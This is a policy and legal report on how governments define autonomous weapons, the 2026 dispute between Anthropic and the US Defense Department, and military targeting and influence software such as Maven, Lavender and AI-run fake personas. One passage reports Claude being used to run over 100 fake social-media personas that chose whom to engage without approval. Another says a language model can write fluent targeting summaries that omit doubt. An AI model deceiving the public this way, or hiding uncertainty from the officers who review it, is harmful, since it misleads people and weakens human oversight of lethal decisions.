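In 2015, two Dutch advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, proposed a definition that the Dutch government then used. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person has decided to deploy it, selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria without human intervention, in an attack that nobody can stop after launch. Most definitions, including the American one, treat the ability to stop a weapon as a safeguard. Under the Dutch definition, a weapon whose attack can be stopped after launch is not autonomous. China's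 third condition also excludes such weapons, but China's definition further requires a weapon to be indiscriminate and to learn.

Britain once had the most demanding definition of an autonomous weapon. A 2017 military manual on drones used the word "autonomous" only for a system that could understand "higher-level intent" and work out for itself how to achieve it. A commander might tell such a system to keep enemy vehicles out of a valley, and the system would decide how. Anything that followed preset rules counted as automated, however complicated the rules. No weapon of the time came close to meeting the definition, so the government could say that it had no plans to build autonomous weapons while it developed highly automated ones. In 2018, a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of other governments.

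Britain has since dropped that test without adopting another official definition. A 2022 policy calls it unacceptable for AI-enabled weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The government later told Parliament that it did not plan to adopt a formal definition. In Geneva, it co-sponsored the 2023 draft articles, which define the weapons much as the United States does.

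The old British test once excluded every possible weapon, but it may no longer do so. AI agents now take a general instruction, work out the steps and carry them out. An armed drone that ran on such an agent might be said to understand higher-level intent in some sense, as the test requires.

### Seven systems under five definitions

The table applies each definition to seven systems. For weapons the United States does not own, the second column gives the category the directive would put them in. Most of the answers come from applying the definitions, not from official rulings.

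| System | US directive | French committee, 2021 | Dutch advisers, 2015 | British manual, 2017 | Geneva text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous and operator-supervised; no senior review for ship defence | Partially autonomous | No, because the crew can stop it | No | Yes |
| Harpy loitering munition | Autonomous; senior review | Partially autonomous | Yes, if nobody can recall it | No | Yes |
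| Anti-radiation missile fired at one known radar | Semi-autonomous | At most partially autonomous | No | No | No |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Outside the directive | At most partially autonomous | Yes, read literally | No | Probably not |
| Drone that locks on after its pilot picks the target | Semi-autonomous | At most partially autonomous | No | No | No |
| Kargu-2, as a UN panel described it | Autonomous; senior review | Partially autonomous | Yes, if nobody can recall it | No | Yes |
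| Armed drone whose human-approval step software can switch off | Autonomous; senior review | Partially autonomous | Depends on whether anyone can still stop it | No | Yes, except perhaps when people pick the target |

The five definitions are most consistent on the missile and the lock-on drone. A person chose the target in both cases, and none of the definitions counts either weapon as fully autonomous. They differ most on weapons that find their own targets within limits that people set, such as the Harpy. A government could therefore promise never to build "fully autonomous weapons", in the French sense, and still buy Harpies.

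The Phalanx is autonomous under the American definition and the Geneva text but not under the Dutch advisers' definition, which excludes weapons that a human operator can stop. That definition would also exclude the Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun that Sari lists as similar. But a gun that fires at an incoming missile has to finish within seconds, so the crew has little time to notice a mistake. Being able to stop such a gun helps much less than being able to stop a drone that circles for an hour.

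The directive excludes mines without discussing whether they would otherwise fit its definition. There is a fairly good case that an anti-vehicle mine would. Once a soldier has armed it, it needs no operator, and it explodes when something meets its preset criteria, such as putting enough weight on a pressure plate. It also meets the Dutch definition, which requires that humans be unable to stop the attack.

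Whether the Geneva definition covers mines depends on what "identify" means. Delegations usually exclude mines on the grounds that a mine does not compare targets. That is true of a mine with a pressure plate, but not of one whose acoustic and magnetic sensors recognise the signature of a tank and ignore a car, because that mine matches what it senses to a stored profile. If delegations want to exclude every mine, they should probably say so in the text, as the United States does in its directive. Otherwise the exclusion will become harder to defend as mines get better sensors.

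The Kargu-2 is a small armed drone made by the Turkish company STM. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya the year before, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons used. It described the drone as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Many news outlets took this as the first use of an autonomous weapon against people.

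If the panel's description is right, the drone is autonomous under the American definition and the Geneva text, and probably under the Dutch one. But the panel did not identify a strike in which a Kargu-2 found its own target. STM's chief executive said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. If that is how the Libyan forces used it, the drone belongs in the row for lock-on drones, and its classification changes under every definition.

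Changing the definition's wording would not settle this case, because the dispute is about what happened. The wreck of a drone may show what its software could do, but not necessarily which mode its operator had chosen. A definition based on capability, like the first sentence of the Geneva text, is easier to apply here than one based on use, because an inspector would need only the software. However, applying the exclusion for targets that the attackers chose would still require knowing how the weapon was used.

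Suppose an army buys a drone that finds possible targets and waits for a person to approve each one, but has a software setting that removes the wait. Read literally, the American definitions make the drone autonomous because it *can* select and engage targets by itself. They also make it semi-autonomous if the army *intends* to use it only with approval.

The directive's rules on review mostly resolve this. They require senior approval for weapons with both modes, and they exempt a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which it is intended to function autonomously. An army could still argue that it never intended anyone to use the autonomous mode. That argument would be weak if the mode appeared in the operator's menu, and stronger if engineers had left it in the code for testing.

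A drone that needs a software update before it can skip the approval step has no autonomous mode when the army buys it. Under the American directive, the update counts as a modification of a non-autonomous weapon, so it needs senior review before installation unless an exemption applies. The definition in the Geneva text has no rule about modifications. Under that definition, the drone is arguably not "capable" of autonomy until the update is installed, though the download might take only minutes.

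Even when a drone already has the setting, it may meet the Geneva definition on one shot and not on the next, depending on who picks the target, as with a Patriot battery. A state that wanted to keep such drones out of any future rules would say that its operators pick every target, and that would be hard to disprove.

### The Anthropic dispute

Suppliers can also set limits, because an army needs their permission to use their software. In 2026, one such limit led to a public dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

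US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include a clause allowing "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services.

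Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's terms in late February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He accepted partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He objected to fully autonomous weapons for now, arguing that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run them and that proper safeguards don't exist.

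Amodei's definition of full autonomy is much broader than the French one. A Harpy-like drone that used Claude to recognise its targets would be fully autonomous under his definition but only partially autonomous under the French committee's. The Phalanx is a less clear case because its crew can watch and intervene, so people are not entirely out of the loop.

The department relied on the law to set the limit. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. His statement resembles Anthropic's position, but "involvement" would include an officer approving a Harpy-like drone for launch, even if nobody chooses the individual target. The department's own directive allows autonomous weapons after review, so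 "all lawful uses" would have included them.

The disagreement about surveillance had the same form. Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, which made a separate prohibition look unnecessary. Amodei was partly worried about legal surveillance. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A rule against illegal surveillance would not prevent this. Both sides could therefore sincerely oppose "mass surveillance" while meaning different things by it.

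The department also objected to a supplier setting any limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An army has good reason not to want to call a supplier during an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage limits. It also found that the company could not see the department's prompts or change a model after delivery, so the limits were only written terms.

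On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". On 27 February, after the company refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the department would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

### How the case stands

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had used two different laws, and the results so far point in opposite directions.

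On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The judge said the department could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law. The majority's view was that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of the three judges dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court does not appear to have decided whether it will. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels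 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government.

Both cases are about the government's power to exclude a supplier. Neither court had to decide what an autonomous weapon is, so even if Anthropic finally wins, its definition would remain only a term in its own contracts. The department can buy from companies that don't insist on such a term. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns.

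### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, including one against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract's wording is narrower. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

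The clause forbids using the model to direct an autonomous weapon only if law or policy requires human control of that weapon, and that condition may rarely apply. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, and the United States has argued in Geneva that judgment and control are different.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It runs the system only in the cloud, with its own safety software and staff, and says that an autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Running only in the cloud is a practical obstacle, since an enemy can jam a drone's link to a data centre. The argument is weaker as a matter of definition, because the Geneva text treats weapons and components that operate together as one system. A model in a data centre that chose targets for a drone could therefore be part of an autonomous weapon. OpenAI could detect and block such a use,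 which Anthropic could not do with the models it had supplied.

On 2 March 2026, OpenAI added a clause that directly addresses Amodei's surveillance example. It prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. Because the clause covers only intentional surveillance, it may not apply when an analyst accidentally collects Americans' data while studying foreigners.

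OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed it, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, questioned this within days. The contract's sentence about testing cites the directive by its 2023 date, but its sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. In June, Trump ordered a new version of the directive. If that version relaxes a requirement for human control, the department could argue that the contract now allows more.

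## Targeting software that recommends and leaves the attack to a human

Anthropic and OpenAI both limited the use of their models in autonomous weapons, but neither limit stops an officer from asking a model which building to bomb. Software that answers such questions is called a decision-support system. It gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations and applies no force itself. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it can describe (flag a vehicle in a video), predict (forecast where enemy troops will go) and recommend (nominate a target or suggest a munition).

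Long before machine learning, armies had expert systems that recommended targets using rules people had written. Newer systems learn patterns from large quantities of phone, image and location data, and can suggest far more targets than analysts could find by going through the data themselves.

### Maven, Habsora and Lavender

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Engineers train image-recognition software on pictures in which people have labelled vehicles, buildings and other objects. The software then labels similar objects in new footage, and analysts decide whether the labels are right. Later versions show these detections on a map with other intelligence, so that staff can choose a target and pass it to a unit that can strike it.

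The US military has confirmed that it uses Maven in this way. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said a person checked the result of every step that involved AI. Central Command had also tried software that recommended weapons and plans of attack, which she said often did worse than people. Bloomberg separately reported that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and that Maven did much worse in snow. Engineers keep retraining the software, so these figures may be out of date, but they show how much the accuracy of image recognition can depend on the weather.

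Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military confirmed in November 2023 that it used the system to produce recommendations quickly, and said the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 in one day. Blanchard and Bruun describe reports that the system is geared to leave little friction between a recommendation and an attack, although a person still formally authorises each strike. Israel has not confirmed that this human check has become a formality.

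Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. By their account, the software learned the characteristics of known members and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Being in a messaging group with a known militant could raise the score, as could changing phones often. Staff chose a cut-off, and people who scored above it became potential targets. One officer said the list had reached 37,000 names at its peak, and that the number changed whenever the cut-off did.

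The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It said the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Both accounts describe a computer system that combined intelligence about individuals. They differ on whether it scored people and whether officers treated a high score as enough. Only the military's records could settle this, and it has not published them.

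### Why the Geneva definition leaves them out

A system meets the Geneva definition only if it can engage a target as well as identify and select it. Lavender, as Abraham describes it, arguably identifies and selects people, since it compares them with a profile and lists some of them. But it can't engage anyone, because an officer has to approve the name and someone else has to drop the bomb.

Sari treats the human decision to attack as part of what decision support means. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish decision support from autonomous weapons by who makes the particular targeting decision. A commander who launches a Harpy lets the weapon choose which radar to attack, whereas decision-support software may suggest a radar but a person decides whether to attack it.

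The legal category can therefore change even if the software's ability to recognise a target stays the same. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that connect decision-support software to fire-control systems, so that it can aim a weapon for the user. The combined system is arguably still decision support if the user decides whether to fire. If engineers remove that step, it is an autonomous weapon, and the decision-support software may be one of its components.

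### "Or support the accomplishment of these tasks"

For a few weeks in 2024, the draft Geneva definition might have covered recommending software. The Chair's opening text for the August session did the opposite. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary* (2024), it expressly excluded "autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Some delegations gave decision-support systems as an example of what this left out, as Article 36's *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024) records. (Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews.)

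Another sentence in the opening text extended the definition to weapon systems that "require only nominal human input after activation". Under it, a weapon would still have counted as autonomous if its operator merely clicked "approve" on each target the computer offered. The sentence would not have covered software without a weapon attached, but it would have made the quality of human approval part of the definition.

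The Group then went through three more versions in a week. The version of 28 August, which Sari calls the Group's first provisional consensus characterization, covered systems that perform the three targeting tasks themselves "or support the accomplishment of these tasks". Read literally, this includes software that suggests targets, because suggesting a target supports selecting one. The text had excluded such software two days earlier.

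By the end of the session, the Chair had dropped the sentence on nominal input. Some delegations thought it belonged elsewhere in the text, while others warned that removing it would let a trivial human action exclude a weapon from the definition. Varella (2024) reports in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* that Panama objected to the deletion because most delegations in the room had supported the idea. Panama and Costa Rica said the Chair had not included them in his consultations. The ICRC complained that most delegations "did not get to see exactly how this sausage was made".

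The next full draft, of 8 November 2024, omitted the words about support. It is unclear who asked for the deletion or why. The Chair's summary does not discuss the clause. Varella blames a small group of heavily armed states for weakening the text in general, but does not connect any of them to this deletion.

One possible explanation for deleting the support clause is in the November draft, which was the first to describe an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and "technological components". If the clause was meant to cover the sensors and computers that help a weapon to attack, the new phrase covered them without also covering every program that helps a person. The deletion also meant that decision support was again left out, as some delegations had wanted in August.

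Campaigners don't seem to have considered the clause a major loss. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* concluded that the characterisation without it "broadly captures the key features" of the systems that need regulating. The group had already asked for decision support to be addressed elsewhere. In August, it challenged governments promoting "responsible" military AI to state their criteria for responsible use and say whether current practice met them. It said a further response would be necessary if the other forums could not answer.

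### The case for exclusion

The simplest reason to exclude this software is that it does intelligence work. Analysts have always recommended targets without being considered weapons. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill someone directly, but a false recommendation leads to a death only if a person accepts it and acts on it.

A treaty on "support" would also be hard to limit. A program that nominates a building as a target supports an attack on it, but so does one that translates an intercepted call, forecasts the wind or finds a road for an ammunition lorry. Blanchard and Bruun note that the Group would have to choose between a very narrow set of systems close to autonomous weapons and a much larger set that it could discuss only superficially or at great length.

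Bringing decision support into the Geneva talks also carries a diplomatic risk. In a February 2025 commentary, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that it could reopen the definition and take the Group "back to square one". The definition was already the hardest part of the negotiation. A wider agenda could have helped states that wanted no result to delay one, and it would have given states worried about their intelligence systems a new reason to object.

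Blanchard and Bruun, who also worked on that commentary, add that the Geneva Group is deliberately neutral about technology, while many worries about decision support are specifically about AI. Examples are models that nobody can explain and training data that misrepresents some groups. Other bodies have more experience with these problems, for example in health care and policing.

The argument about where a treaty would stop works well against the 2024 wording, because "support" has no obvious limit. It is weaker against a narrower category that covers only software that nominates particular people or objects for attack. That category would include Lavender, as reported, and Habsora, but not translation software or weather forecasts. Like paragraph 25, it would have borderline cases, such as a map that colours some houses red without recommending anything.

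### The case for a rule

Those who want rules on decision support cite its reported use. Stop Killer Robots (2024) told the Geneva Group that human approval of the software's suggestions in Gaza had reportedly been minimal, and that this had contributed directly to massive harm to civilians. RSIS's *The Case for AI-Based Decision Support Systems Oversight* (2024) called for more transparency about such systems and a clearer, broader legal framework. The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo have argued that armies' demand for speed makes unregulated decision support dangerous to civilians.

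Speed is a risk even when each recommendation is as good as a human analyst's. An army that can find 100 targets a day can attack more places in a week, and has less time to discover that a family has moved into one of them. If software doubles the number of attacks and the proportion of mistakes stays the same, the number of mistakes doubles. A rule that applies to each attack separately will not capture this increase, because no single attack is more likely to be a mistake than before.

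Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for governments to respond. They could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, which would draw on a decade of expertise on human control but have the drawbacks described above. They could set up a separate process, perhaps within the General Assembly's work on military AI, the REAIM summits or an expert group under the Geneva body. This would let them consider human rights and data protection too, but it would take time and might produce rules that conflict with those on autonomous weapons. Or they could rely only on general principles for military AI, which would be flexible but probably not detailed enough to prevent particular mistakes.

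The two researchers say the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of these options. Their first recommendation is that states consider whether they need a dedicated process. The voluntary Pathways to Action of February 2026 are closest to the third option.

A separate process for this software now looks more practical than adding it to the Geneva instrument. The Group has two years to draft that instrument, and its working definition excludes this software. The separate process could still use some of the Group's work. Blanchard and Bruun point out that audit trails, clear chains of command and ways to investigate incidents are useful for both kinds of system. Decision support also needs its own rules, including rules on who must verify an output, at what stage, and how staff should tell the next person in the chain how uncertain the output is.

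How much it matters that definitions exclude this software depends mostly on whether the person who approves the target makes a real decision. If so, existing law already applies to that person. Otherwise, the arrangement is close to an autonomous weapon even though a person approves the target, and Blanchard and Bruun call this use a "de facto" autonomous weapon.

### What an approving officer has to do

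Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target before attacking it into four parts: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and establishing which person or object the attackers will hit.

Software can do much of the first part and help with the fourth, for example by matching a phone number to an address. The second is harder to automate, because judging whether an informant is credible depends on context that is difficult to put into a formula. On the third, a score for how much someone resembles a militant is evidence of their status but not a legal conclusion.

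An officer can therefore rely on software and still make a real decision, but only with enough time and with information that did not come from the software. Suppose a program flags a man because his phone was often close to a commander's phone. An officer who sees only the same location data, presented by the same program, will probably repeat any mistake the program made. A second source might show that the man is the commander's neighbour, or that he sold the phone a month ago.

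Blanchard and Bruun note that the software's design can cause this problem even when nobody makes an error. The software is meant to simplify what the sensors collected by leaving most of it out. If it leaves out a fact that would have changed the officer's mind, the officer has no reason to look for it.

### Twenty seconds per name

The best-known figures on human review come from Abraham's article on Lavender. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was a man. Officers also told Abraham that the army approved wide use of the lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the system was right about a person's link to Hamas about 90% of the time.

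If that error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The check the officer described would have caught some errors, such as a woman listed in place of a male relative. It would have missed others, such as a man listed because he had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone.

The number of names helps explain why the reviews were short. Twenty officers splitting 37,000 names would finish in a little over ten hours at 20 seconds per name. At half an hour per name, they would need about 925 hours, or almost four months of eight-hour days. An army that wants to check that many names carefully needs many more analysts, which removes much of the software's advantage.

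These figures come from a few anonymous people, and the military disputes their account. They are reasonably good evidence that some officers approved some targets in seconds, but they don't show how common this was or how many of the people wrongly listed were attacked. The 90% figure is also less informative than it looks, because it depends on what the checkers counted as a link to Hamas. Hamas has civilian employees as well as fighters, and a civilian employee is not a lawful target merely because of the job.

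### Experiments on automation bias

Two published experiments test automation bias, or over-trust in a machine's output, on tasks that resemble targeting.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran a study in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could then change their answers after receiving advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves, and how well trained or tested the adviser was said to be also affected how much they relied on the advice.

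In a simulation by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), participants controlled an imaginary armed drone. They briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to say which it was and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, though they did not know its answers were random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

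Neither experiment tested intelligence officers with real targets. Most participants were members of the public who had no training in the task beyond the experiment itself and faced no consequences for mistakes. Soldiers might do better because they know the equipment, or worse because they are tired and under pressure to meet a quota. The simulation also made the images hard to remember, so participants had good reason to doubt themselves. In the first study, people who knew the most about AI were less biased than those who knew a little, which gives some support to training, but a two-day course may not have the same effect as knowledge people already have.

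If targeting software is right 90% of the time and an officer alone is right 70% of the time, an officer who always agrees with the software will make fewer errors than one who ignores it. But the officer's approval then adds no protection, and an army shouldn't describe it as a safeguard. Approval helps only if the officer can recognise at least some of the cases in which the software is wrong.

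An army could test how carefully its officers review targeting recommendations by inserting some it knows to be wrong, at a stage well before any attack, and recording how many the officers catch. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures. Counting how often officers reject recommendations is not enough, because a low rate could mean either good software or careless officers. If officers missed too many of the inserted errors, the army could lengthen the minimum review time until they caught enough.

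### Language models and the strikes on Iran

Large language models add recommendations written in ordinary sentences. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose a munition for a target. The Intercept reported in November 2024 on the "worthless" advice about air strikes in the company's own advertising.

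In 2026, the US military confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" in its conflict with Iran, according to Fox News. Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, reports that the tools included Anthropic's Claude, and that the military kept using it during its dispute with the company. She also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces had used Claude a few weeks earlier in the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Varella, a campaigner, connects this use directly to weapons targeting.

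The military kept using the model after the president had ordered agencies to drop it, which is good evidence that the military valued it but weak evidence about targeting. "Use" could mean summarising intercepted messages, drafting orders or proposing targets, and these carry very different risks. The evidence doesn't show how long people spent checking the output or how often the model was wrong, so it can neither confirm nor refute the military's usual assurance that people make the decisions.

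Language models could make approval better or worse. A model can summarise the evidence for and against a target on one page and list its sources, which would help an officer who has ten minutes. It can also write an equally fluent page about a target it has misidentified. An image recogniser at least gives a low score to an object that may not be a tank. The page can leave out such doubt unless the designers require the model to state it, and an officer who never opens the sources has no way to notice the omission.

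### Whether the software needs a legal review

A decision-support system that falls outside the Geneva definition may still need a review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which covers new means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. Blanchard and Bruun think autonomous weapons clearly need such a review, but they find it much less clear whether decision support does, especially when it is a single piece of software inside a larger system.

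The ICRC argues that decision-support software is a means of warfare when an army integrates it into a weapon platform, and a method of warfare when it influences how the army uses its weapons. Under this reading, a program that points an anti-aircraft gun at drones would need an Article 36 review as a means, and Habsora would probably need one as a method. Buchan also counts software that helps people pick targets as a means. Sari's argument that decision support is not a weapon doesn't contradict either view, because Article 36 also covers means and methods of warfare.

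The main objection is that it is unclear where the category would end. Maps and weather forecasts also influence how armies use weapons, yet they do not undergo legal review. Some states may also think that a tool that only informs people cannot break the law of targeting, because the people who attack must obey that law anyway. A review before the software enters service might also reveal little, because software that recognises targets well in a desert may fail in a city, and engineers may retrain it every few weeks.

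These are reasons to limit the reviews and repeat them, but not to skip them. A review assesses whether the normal or expected use of something would be lawful. For software that nominates targets, normal use includes the procedure around it: the cut-off score, the number of names per day, the time per name and the sources that an officer must consult. A lawyer who examined only the code of a system like the one Abraham describes might find nothing unlawful, but would have a serious question about verification after learning that officers would spend 20 seconds on each name. The lawyer could approve the software on condition that officers check a second, independent source, and require a new review if the army changed the cut-off.

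Even if every party to the Protocol accepted the ICRC's reading, it would not bind the United States or Israel, the two countries whose systems are best documented, because neither has joined the Protocol. The question is more immediate for European governments, nearly all of which are parties. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, and members that use it in their own operations will have to decide whether their lawyers should review it first.

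## Influence operations and the idea of an information weapon

An influence operation is an organised effort to use information, true or false, to change what a foreign or enemy audience believes or does. Such an operation may never involve an attack, whereas decision-support software helps people decide whom to attack. AI makes influence operations cheaper because one program can write posts in many languages, invent the people who appear to post them and answer anyone who replies.

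In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for several clients. The model wrote text and decided when each account should comment on, like or share a real user's post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state campaigns but did not establish that a state was behind them.

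Apart from the lack of violence, this system came fairly close to fitting the description in paragraph 25 of the Geneva report. It picked out people to approach and interacted with them, apparently without an operator approving each contact. But paragraph 25 requires a weapon and the ability to kill, and the personas had neither. Most national manuals would exclude them too, because nobody designed or intended them to cause physical harm.

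### What counts as an attack

Most of the IHL rules that protect civilians from fighting apply only to "attacks", which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". The best-known attempt to apply these rules to cyber operations is the Tallinn Manual, which a group of legal experts wrote for the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE). The manual has no official status. CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* describes it as the experts' view, not that of NATO or any state, and the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) reported that the coming third edition will likewise be "academic work, not law".

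Under Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The manual defines a cyber weapon by the same effects. Its commentary does not count psychological operations as attacks because they are not violent. For example, the experts concluded that a fake tweet announcing that a deadly disease is spreading fast would not break the ban on terrorising civilians, even if it was meant to cause panic, because it is neither an attack nor a threat of one.

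They left room for one possible exception. They thought "injury" could reasonably include severe mental suffering, partly because the law already prohibits violence whose main purpose is to spread terror. A program that sent thousands of parents convincing fake videos of their children being tortured might cause such suffering, but ordinary propaganda would not.

Governments' own positions, which CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* collects, differ more than the manual might suggest:

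- Israel requires physical harm and says that psychological warfare has never counted as an attack.
- France says that knocking an enemy propaganda site offline is not an attack.
- Germany includes "harmful effects" on persons, which read literally could cover psychological harm, though Germany does not say so.
- Pakistan lists using digital technology to spread "fear and chaos among the civilian population through disinformation" as a cyberattack that IHL must outlaw.

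Pakistan's position is the closest of these to treating an influence campaign as an attack. It also seems to be partly a proposal, since Pakistan is saying what the law must prohibit. Under the other three, a campaign like the one Anthropic found would almost certainly not count as an attack, even in wartime.

### False messages that get people killed

A message can still lead to deaths. Several governments, including Denmark, Norway and the United States, count an operation's indirect harm if the attacker could foresee it. The standard example, according to CCDCOE, is an operation against a power network that cuts off a hospital's electricity and kills patients in intensive care. Israel requires "adequate causal proximity" between the operation and the harm.

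Unlike a power cut, a lie does harm only if its victims believe it and act on it. That probably matters less than how predictable their response is. If an army fakes an air-traffic instruction that sends a pilot into a mountain, the pilot did what pilots are trained to do, and most lawyers would readily call it an attack. If the army spreads a rumour that a vaccine is poisonous, some people may die months later, after many separate decisions, and the link between the rumour and the deaths is much weaker.

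Fake evacuation orders fall between these cases. Vanuatu, which often has cyclones and earthquakes, raised the problem at a UN meeting on 20 July 2026. According to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Vanuatu's delegate said a fabricated evacuation notice or weather warning could send communities towards danger, which made synthetic content "a safety-of-life issue". If an army used such a notice to send villagers into a minefield, saying that it had only published information would be a weak defence.

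An incident in the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran came closer to this line than most propaganda does. On 23 June, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, killing dozens of people. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that a network of more than 50 fake X accounts had posted a video of an explosion at the prison gate while the bombing was still going on. The video was probably AI-generated, and some news outlets shared it as real. Accounts in the network then urged people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates. Citizen Lab judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, was most likely responsible.

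The video alone was not an attack under any of the positions above except perhaps Pakistan's. The call to go to the prison is harder to classify. If its senders expected more bombs to fall there, they could foresee deaths, and the call might therefore qualify as an attack. If they knew the raid was over, the main dangers were Iranian guards and damaged buildings. Citizen Lab did not report that anyone was hurt because of the posts.

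Even when a message amounts to an attack, the software that wrote it need not be a weapon. The Tallinn experts' definition includes things *used* to cause injury, so a video generator could become a cyber weapon for one operation. National manuals mostly define a weapon by what its makers or users designed or intended it to do, and video generators are designed for other purposes. The Geneva text would probably not apply either way, because a program that lures people towards a danger does not itself apply force to them.

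### Rules that apply without an attack

The law of war permits a good deal of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I allows ruses of war and lists "misinformation" as an example. In March 2022, a hacked news site showed a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. If Russia made the video, it was probably a lawful ruse, since armies may trick enemy soldiers into giving up.

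The exception is perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely promising a protection that the law guarantees. An army that faked a Red Cross message offering wounded soldiers safe passage, and then shot those who came, would commit perfidy whether a person or a model had written the message.

The Protocol also prohibits "threats of violence" whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Using an AI system to phone every household in a city in a cloned voice and say that bombers would destroy the city that night could break this rule, even if no attack followed. A genuine warning to leave before an attack is different, because the law often requires one.

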